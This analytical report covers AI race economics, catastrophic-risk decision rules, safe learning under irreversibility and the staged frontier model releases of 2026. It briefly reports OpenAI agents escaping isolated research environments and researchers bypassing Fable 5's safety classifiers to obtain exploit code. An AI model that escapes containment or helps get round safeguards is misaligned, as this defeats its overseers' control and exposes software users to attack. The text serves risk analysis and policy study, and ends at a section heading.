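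OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Common limits would reduce that competitive disadvantage if everyone kept to them. However, the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have, and the guarantee that Koh and Sanguanmoo prove depends on a regulator that can stop a firm at the limit.

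## Rivals and the pressure to release first

The running example has so far assumed that the developer has no rivals, so it loses no customers by waiting. If it cannot withdraw the system and will learn the truth after one period, waiting is worth 0.828 and releasing now is worth 0.38. When a rival may take some customers in the meantime, waiting is better only if the developer expects to keep more than 0.38/0.828, or 46 percent, of the benefit it would have had alone. If it expects to keep 30 percent, waiting is worth only 0.25 and it should release now, even though the system is no safer than before and the developer would still learn the truth after one period.

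Developers also release too early because they don't bear all of the harm. A developer that bears a quarter of it values immediate release at 1.9 × (1 − 0.08 × 2.5), or 1.52. That is far above the 0.828 it expects from waiting, so it releases immediately even if it has no rival. It would have to bear at least 71 percent of the harm before waiting became the better choice. An agreement among developers can remove the fear of losing customers, but liability, a tax or a regulator is needed to make them count the harm to everyone else.

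### Preemption

Competition can shorten the wait even when second place is worth having. Suppose that information improves gradually, so that the value of releasing first rises evenly from 0.38 today to 0.828 in twelve months, and that whoever comes second gets 0.5. In month twelve, second place is worth about 60 percent as much as first, which passes the test above. But if two developers both plan to release then, each can do better by releasing in month eleven. Each foresees this and plans for month ten, and so on. This continues until the planned release is about 3.2 months away, when coming first is worth 0.5, the same as coming second. The developers therefore give up almost nine months of learning.

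Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) modelled two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts. Fear of coming second can bring the first adoption forward until the leader earns no more than the follower. When being first is worth little, both firms may instead adopt late and at the same time.

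Later economic models added uncertainty, and with it the option to wait. In Weeds's *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), rivals may all hold back before racing if the technology is uncertain enough.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

One might expect the fear of a catastrophe to hold rivals back in the same way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. In the model, two equally capable countries race to deploy an AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. If the system is safe it is worth V, and the country that comes second gets a share S of this, probably close to zero. With probability μ the system is unsafe, and both countries lose D, whichever of them deployed it. More time for safety research lowers μ. The expected payoffs are

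leader: (1 − S)(1 − μ)V − μD − I

follower: S(1 − μ)V − μD.

The expected loss μD is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − μ)],

which does not contain D at all. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds

(I + μD) / [(1 − S)(1 − μ)].

Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose. If μ is 8 percent, I is 1, D is 10 and the winner takes everything, the region runs from a V of 1.09 to 1.96. The two countries together gain only if V is above 2.83. If D rises to 100, deployment still begins at 1.09, but the leader expects to lose unless V is above 9.8.

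For the same reason, Tan expects a limited disaster to do little to stop the race. It would raise the countries' estimate of D, the damage from a catastrophe, but D doesn't affect when they deploy unless each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In that case a higher D speeds up the race, because letting the rival go first looks more dangerous. However, a disaster might also raise their estimate of μ, the probability that a system is unsafe, and that would delay deployment. If μ rose to 50 percent, deployment would begin at 2 instead of 1.09. Developers did pause after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but only for weeks, and they paused training and testing rather than the final deployment that Tan describes.

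Tan's main remedy is a liability that falls only on the country or company that deploys. If it is due only when the system proves unsafe, it must be at least 2D, or 20 in the example, to delay deployment until both sides together gain from it. Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. The deposit could be much smaller than 2D, since a certain loss of 1.6 deters as much as an 8 percent chance of losing 20. In this example, guaranteeing the loser of the race about 31 percent of the prize would also delay deployment until both sides together gain.

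The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one country waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If V is 1.5, the leader expects to lose 0.42 and the follower 0.8, but neither loses anything if neither deploys. Each country does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to deploy or to wait. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their analysis applies before a race begins, and that this race is already under way.

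### Why models of the race disagree

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses its level of safety once. Safety slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. Adding teams, making them more hostile to one another, or telling them how far the others have got can raise the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also has developers decide only once, and adds market structure. In its model, when more companies divide a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed.

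Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the haste comes from the contest itself. Each of N companies chooses what share of its computing to spend on more capable models, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. A company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)w,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and w at one half, this comes to about 8.3 percent. A rule that set the same research share for all of them would accept the delay for only 0.25 percent, because it counts the danger to every company and leaves nobody behind.

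In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. The contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, and the rest comes from the danger that each company imposes on the others. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the difference.

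Greater danger can also produce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the maximum development speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), while a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α.

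Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. Slowing down together then costs each firm 5 percent of growth a year, and slowing down alone costs 10 percent. If the hazard is constant whenever development is ahead of safety, the outcomes are:

| Hazard per year | What the firms can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| below 5% | race, because even joint restraint costs more than it saves |
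| 5% to 10% | either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| above 10% | keep pace with safety, because always racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that races |

The models differ mainly in what a developer achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back achieves nothing because the rival deploys at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends on the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer at least until the rival catches up, and the rival may slow down too. The effect of openness also depends on how developers can respond to each other. A team that chooses its safety level only once can use news of a close race only to decide how much safety to give up. A firm that can change speed can also respond when a rival tries to pull ahead, which gives the rival less reason to try.

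Experiments have not yet settled which assumptions are closer to real behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour, but these findings are exploratory. The risk in the experiment was also private, whereas the race models above concern a danger everyone shares.

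### "I hold back if you do"

Suppose two developers have the same kind of system with the same possible flaw, and each bears 80 percent of the harm its own release does. A developer that releases alone takes the whole market, and otherwise they divide it equally. One developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.41 | 0 |
| Release | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and each gets 0.34, although each would get 0.41 if both waited. If each could commit to waiting on condition that the other also waited, neither would have a reason to refuse.

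In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved that such voluntary conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome of a two-player game that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against the other's worst behaviour. Here each player can secure 0.34, so mutual waiting and mutual release both qualify. The theorem does not establish which outcome the players will reach.

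If two developers each promise "I wait if you wait," they keep their promises whether both wait or both release, so the promises don't determine which happens. The theorem solves this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment instead of on the other developer's action. A developer could promise to wait if its rival has signed the same promise, and to release otherwise. For this to work, each developer must be able to read the other's commitment, and something must prevent either from backing out once the other has acted. The theorem assumes this enforcement exists.

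If no court or regulator enforces the promise, the threat of a future race may. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps pace with safety as long as the other does, and races forever after any breach. This works less well if firms can hide what they have built. Suppose rivals learn of a new model only when its maker deploys it. With the numbers above, a hazard of 6 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the agreement then holds only if the maker deploys the model within about 2.1 years of building it. With a longer delay, a firm can build a secret lead large enough to make the later race worthwhile. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, the limit falls to about one year.

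*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Each may also suspect that the other will never stop. If they trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

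Even a perfectly enforced agreement between rivals can remove only the effect of competition, and the developers may still neglect harm to outsiders. If the two developers each bore a quarter of the harm instead of 80 percent, both would get 0.76 by releasing and 0.41 by waiting, so neither would want the agreement. They want it only if each bears at least 71 percent of the harm, the same threshold as for a developer without a rival.

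### The pledges and the accord of September 2026

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Neither man committed to a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* starts from this exchange.

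Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he argued that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and he, Hassabis and Musk supported the general idea of pacing.

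The promise about evaluators was the most definite of these. Both the theorem and the threat of a future race depend on rivals being able to observe each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh expect such evaluators to make pacing easier to sustain, because rivals would learn about a powerful model before its release. But the evaluators would have to report a company's progress to its rivals, as well as reporting safety problems to the company. The leaders expressed support for pacing but did not agree on a speed limit, a way to measure speed or a penalty.

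On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results and does not cover how fast they develop AI. Each company therefore has as much to gain from developing AI quickly as it did before.

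Better safety work can still reduce the risk, but competition offsets part of the gain. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies also increase the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, it would be 4 percent. The accord's text allows its controls to be made law later, but each company would still decide how fast to develop its systems.

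Since then, the companies have made more progress on observation than on enforcement. METR and Redwood Research published their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI decided largely on its own when to resume training. Its November proposal for capability limits did not settle how they would be enforced. The September pledges have therefore not become the kind of commitment the theorem describes.

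A binding agreement among American companies would also face difficulties under competition law, since rivals that agree to develop more slowly are restricting what they offer. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and critics of pacing have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. The agreement would also face competition from abroad. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. An agreement within one country could use that time, but a longer agreement would need the rival country to join.

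### What rivals teach, and what a lone pause achieves

One argument for competition is that it speeds up useful learning. If only use can reveal a flaw, two developers that agree to wait learn nothing about it. When release is irreversible, waiting without learning is worth less than releasing to everyone (0.18 against 0.38), so both developers would be worse off than if they had raced.

A developer may also learn from a rival's release without releasing anything itself. If their systems have the same flaws and the rival's failures become public, the waiting developer will know the truth about its own system after one period, so it should wait if it would still keep more than 46 percent of the benefit. But each developer would prefer the other to go first, so neither may release. Bolton and Harris analysed this kind of free-riding in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999).

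Racing is a wasteful way to solve that problem, since the best first stage in this case covered only 65 percent of users. Developers would do better to agree on the size of early releases and on sharing failure reports than on a general pause.

The objection that a lone pause only changes who leads is partly right. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from removing the company's own contribution to the danger, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent if its rivals had not reacted.

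That result depends on each company adding its own share of the hazard, which fits accidents and misuse because they happen separately at each company. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that pauses alone reduces it only until a rival catches up. A company with a six-month lead can therefore reduce the danger for at most about six months by pausing, and one that is already behind cannot reduce it at all.

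Who takes over the lead also matters. A company that believes its rivals are less careful can argue that pausing would make the world more dangerous. Similar reasoning lies behind Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge and OpenAI's clause about rivals. In Tan's model, this belief adds D times the difference in the probability of an unsafe system to the value of going first. With D at 10, a difference of two percentage points lowers the value at which a country deploys from 1.09 to 0.87. Rivals can believe this about each other, but they cannot all be right. Outside evaluators who compared the companies' safety could show which of them, if any, had grounds for the belief.

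## Catastrophic failure of unknown probability

A developer that releases a flawed system can usually withdraw it, pay for the damage and do better with the next one. After a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, withdrawal comes too late to help, so the exit option is worth nothing. Nobody can pay for the damage or use what they learned from the failure in a later stage.

Small risks also accumulate. If each release carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one of fifty releases causes one is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent. Even after fifty releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three. To keep the total risk low indefinitely, a developer has to make later releases safer than earlier ones. If the first release carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk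 of the one before, the total never reaches 2 percent.

A small first stage also protects people less against catastrophe than against ordinary harm, which it limits by exposing fewer users. If one escaped agent or one engineered virus is enough to cause a catastrophe, releasing the system to a tenth of users may make the catastrophe less likely but not smaller. The developer has to learn from tests, near misses and lesser failures, and stop the release before a catastrophe happens.

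### Four decision rules and one case

Suppose the system in the running example has no ordinary flaw. Without a catastrophe, full release over both periods is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while holding the system back is worth 0. But the system might cause a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. Three research groups put the probability at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. The developer gives these estimates weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, so the weighted average is 0.136 percent.

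Release has an expected value of 1.9 − 0.00136 × 1,000 = 0.54, so a developer that considers only expected value releases the system. The most pessimistic group has a tenth of the weight but accounts for almost three-quarters of the expected loss. The decision also depends on the assumed loss of 1,000, which nobody can measure. If the loss were above about 1,400, the developer should hold the system back.

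*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs AI-driven growth against the risk of extinction. The calculations in the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), start from the value Americans place on a year of their own lives, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 percent / 1 percent = 10 times yearly consumption.

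How soon that happens depends on utility, the measure of how much people benefit from what they consume. The more sharply the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer, the sooner they should stop risking their lives for it. Economists describe this with a number γ:

| Utility | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
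| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit. In Jones's figures for γ = 2, life today has a utility of 6, and life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, people should stop at once in all three cases, because the ratio of 5 is already below 6. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

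The conclusion changes if AI also helps people live longer. Longer lives are measured in the same units as the lives at risk, and their value doesn't shrink as people get richer, so Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable. Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early rests on the same consideration.

With a cap on the probability of ruin, a developer doesn't have to assign a value to extinction. It rejects every option whose probability of catastrophe is above a limit ε and chooses the best remaining option. If ε is 0.1 percent, the average estimate of 0.136 percent is too high, so the developer holds the system back, and would do so even if the release were worth 190 instead of 1.9.

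A cap on the risk of each release can still allow a large total risk. Ten releases at 0.09 percent each would all be acceptable, although together they carry a risk of 0.9 percent. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap existential risk at, for example, 1 percent per company per month. Three companies at that limit would create a risk of about 30 percent in a year.

Both rules so far need a single probability, and the three groups disagree by a factor of 100. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out a rule for someone who has a set C of probability distributions and no way to choose among them. It is to pick the option a with the highest value of

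min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

which is the lowest expected utility that the option has under any distribution in the set. They proved that people choose in this way if they satisfy a weakened version of the usual axioms of rational choice and like to hedge when they don't know the odds. In the example, release is worth 1.9 − 10 = −8.1 on the most pessimistic estimate, so the developer holds the system back. If a fourth group estimated 10 percent, the figure would fall to −98.1, however poor that group's evidence was. People who use this rule therefore have to agree on which estimates deserve a place in the set.

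The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This doesn't settle whether to release a system. Under a strong version, nobody may do something that could plausibly cause a catastrophe until they have shown that it is safe, so the developer in the example must hold the system back.

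Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that inaction has risks too, so the strong version can forbid every option. Suppose that holding the system back leaves the world open to a pandemic that the system would have prevented, also with a loss of 1,000. The average estimate of that probability is 0.05 percent, but one group puts it at 1.5 percent. The rules then lead to these choices:

| Rule | If holding back is safe | If holding back risks a pandemic |
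|---|---|---|
| Expected value | release (0.54 against 0) | release (0.54 against −0.5) |
| Cap of 0.1 percent | hold back | hold back |
| Best worst case | hold back (0 against −8.1) | release (−8.1 against −15) |
| Strong precaution | hold back | neither option allowed |

Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to decisions that meet three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives must have unacceptable possible outcomes. The principle then applies when holding back is safe, provided the gain of 1.9 matters little. It doesn't apply when holding back risks a pandemic, because no option guarantees an acceptable outcome.

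In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that the standard of evidence used to reject an activity must not also rule out the precaution against it. If one group's estimate is enough evidence to rule out release, such an estimate is also enough to rule out holding back, so people need a stricter standard. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

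These replies make the principle usable, but people must still judge which dangers are realistic. Sunstein's objection is strongest when holding back is permanent. A developer that waits six months for a test result can still release the system afterwards, so the world faces the dangers of going without it for only six months.

### Fat tails

The size of the loss is known in this case, but often nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that such uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than standard calculations assume, and that learning doesn't fully remove the effect.

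Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. If a scientist knows the curve's mean and spread, the chance that the next value is more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in a billion. If the scientist has to estimate both from ten earlier measurements, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. More measurements reduce this chance, but the probability of sufficiently extreme values still falls much more slowly than under a bell curve, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. If harm grows faster than probability falls, the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss, and under Weitzman's assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit. Weitzman concludes that the fat tail can easily matter more than how heavily the analysis discounts the future.

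For the AI release, suppose that the chance of a loss greater than L is 0.01/√L for every L above 1. The chance of losing more than 100 is then 0.1 percent. If no loss can exceed M, the expected loss is

0.01 + 0.02 × (√M − 1).

This is 0.19 if M is 100, about 2 if M is 10,000, and about 20 if M is a million. The developer should release a system worth 1.9 in the first case and hold it back in the other two.

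The main objection is that an infinite expected loss requires an infinite possible loss. The economist William Nordhaus points out that the infinite expectation comes from combining fat tails with unlimited exposure. If even extinction counts as a finite loss, the expected loss is finite too. People don't behave as though they would pay any price to remove a tiny risk of disaster. An infinite expected loss could also result from asteroids, engineered viruses or a decision not to develop AI, so it couldn't be used to decide which danger to reduce first.

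Weitzman responded to Nordhaus the same year in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but the expected loss still depends heavily on M. In the example, it grows tenfold when M rises from 10,000 to a million, and no past event shows which limit is right. A developer that justifies a release by its expected value should therefore show how the result changes with the largest loss it allows for. A cap on the probability of ruin avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

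### Having a dangerous system and advancing to a stronger one

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines a limit on catastrophic risk with worst-case reasoning. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than a fixed time so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, so it can guarantee both promises only if it could keep them at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

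The model separates two dangers. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates with each month of use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. Let F be capability, v the speed at which it rises, and S the stock of safety knowledge. The monthly hazard is

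[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is the state hazard before any safety research and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained.

A developer that advances at half the speed faces half the step hazard each month for twice as many months, so the total step hazard stays the same while the total state hazard doubles. Suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a month and the step hazards on the way to the final system add up to 20 percent. An 18-month advance then has a cumulative hazard of 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32 percent chance of catastrophe. Over 36 months, the chance is 43 percent. Slowing down therefore mainly helps if people use the time to make later systems safer.

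The risk of catastrophe also depends on how a developer slows down. In Gan's main scenario, limiting the share of computing that goes to capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer resumes with more computing and spends less time at the dangerous levels near the end.

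The inputs of this scenario are mainly one forecasting group's judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project is again the source of the 18 months at full speed, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the year that a rival would need to catch up. It also thinks that strict risk limits could cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan uses that last figure to estimate how productive safety research is. The calculation then runs as follows:

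1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. Even if all computing goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The developer has 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the estimate, no plan can keep both promises.

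Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. For a year, the developer puts all its computing into safety research and does not advance. Its computing doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and put the rest into safety research.

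At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the estimate, it can use a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces the loss to 4.1 percent. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore reduce customers' losses considerably.

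The best time to pause depends on how much danger lies ahead. At the start, the cumulative hazard still to come is 1.386. Another month of safety research at the usual level reduces this by about 0.119, while the existing system adds only 0.002 during the wait. After month 15.9, pausing for another month does more harm than good, because the system in use is already dangerous and little of the advance remains. Bostrom instead advises pausing just before full deployment, because he expects research on the actual system to be more productive. Gan finds that if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, a 12-month pause should start in month 9.2. That pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Neither pause keeps the hazard below the ceiling.

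The figure of 57 depends partly on the ceiling, which Gan set so that a developer complying with it would use exactly the year of delay. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, with the same ceiling and equally productive research, the final hazard would be about 4.4 times the ceiling, and the minimum time would fall from 17.2 months to about 6.

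The ceiling alone gives weak protection. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plan's risk is much lower only because its hazard is well below that level for most of the period. Gan suggests that a budget for the cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. Either rule requires outside assessors to estimate a hazard of a few percent a month, which they cannot do from a record with no catastrophes.

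### Learning when errors are irreparable

Most theories of machine learning assume that a program can try everything and recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why this fails when some mistakes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A learner that knows nothing about either action cannot find out which is which without risking low rewards forever.

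The proposed solution is to let the learner ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the same situation. At each step, an ordinary learning method proposes an action, and the learner compares the situation with earlier ones in which the mentor took that action. If none is similar enough, the learner asks the mentor and copies what the mentor does. Otherwise it usually acts without asking.

Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, the learner's total shortfall compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T. In the long run, the learner therefore performs almost as well as the mentor and rarely needs help. When the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as T grows. A learner that expects to act for longer uses a stricter test of similarity, so its risks don't accumulate as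 those of the fifty releases do.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The mentor can answer at every step, before the learner acts.
- An action that is safe in one situation is about as safe in a similar one.
- The learner sees the whole situation and recognises unfamiliar ones perfectly.
- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class of policies that is not too complex.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet, and Plaut and colleagues call the reliable detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem. Learning can also be very slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, over a million steps the limit is about 3 percent of steps when n is 1, but 53 percent when n is 10. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor. A learner mentored by a careful surgeon may become nearly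 as safe as the surgeon, but people supervising a new kind of AI may not recognise the dangerous action.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare three ways to protect against an AI agent's mistakes: reviewing its actions, making them reversible, and preventing some actions altogether, for example by never giving the agent permission to make certain payments. They claim that no amount of review or reversibility can replace prevention when the harm would be irreversible.

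To state this exactly, let p be the highest probability of a catastrophic action under any of a finite set of scenarios, and θ the smallest loss that such an action causes. Their measure of risk is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. Without prevention, in the least favourable scenario, this is at least

θ × min(1, p/0.01),

however much review and reversibility the developer adds. In their numerical example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59 percent, so the average is at least about $29,700. The firm's limit is $2,500. Under the cheapest plan that meets all the firm's limits, about 99 percent of the irreversible actions have to be impossible.

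The proof assumes that losses add up, that enough review or reversibility can reduce recoverable harm almost to zero, and that neither has any effect on irreversible harm. The conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, because if review cannot stop the catastrophic action, it follows almost at once that more review will not help. Nagaraj and Lee accept that review can partly replace prevention if it can block the action, and that whether it can must be judged for each system. If review stopped more than about 92 percent of such actions, the lower limit in their example would fall below $2,500 and no longer prove that prevention was necessary. They describe all their numbers as illustrative.

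The two results are compatible because the supervision happens at different times. The mentor answers before the learner acts, while the review that Nagaraj and Lee consider comes too late to stop the irreversible action. A bank whose employee must approve each large payment is closer to the mentor case, and one that checks payments at the end of the day is closer to Nagaraj and Lee's.

Prevention can fail too, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from isolated research environments. A developer that relies on isolation should include the chance of escape in its estimate of p, even if it believes it has made escape impossible.

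## The staged releases of 2026 tested against the theory

In five releases of frontier models in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google faced the choices that the theory describes. In four, the main worry was that the model's skill at finding software weaknesses would also help attackers. In the fifth, the main worry was the model's own behaviour.

| System | First customers | Time until wider access | Who decided on wider access |
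|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | about 50 organisations from early April, about 150 more from June | two months | Anthropic, until the US government intervened |
| GPT-5.6 | about 20 companies from 26 June | 13 days | OpenAI and the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra | selected organisations from 3 September | a few days, as planned | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | governments and vetted partners from 30 September | about two weeks | Google |
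| GPT-6.1 Astra | none | cancelled | OpenAI |

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in early April but did not offer it to the public. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners and describes the aim as giving defenders a head start in using the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses by 2 June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. A public release would have to wait for safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

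Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but with classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Releasing it so soon is hard to reconcile with the statement of 2 June, although Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Government agencies, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had also spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards.

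On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but it now blocked more harmless programming requests.

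### GPT-5.6 under government review

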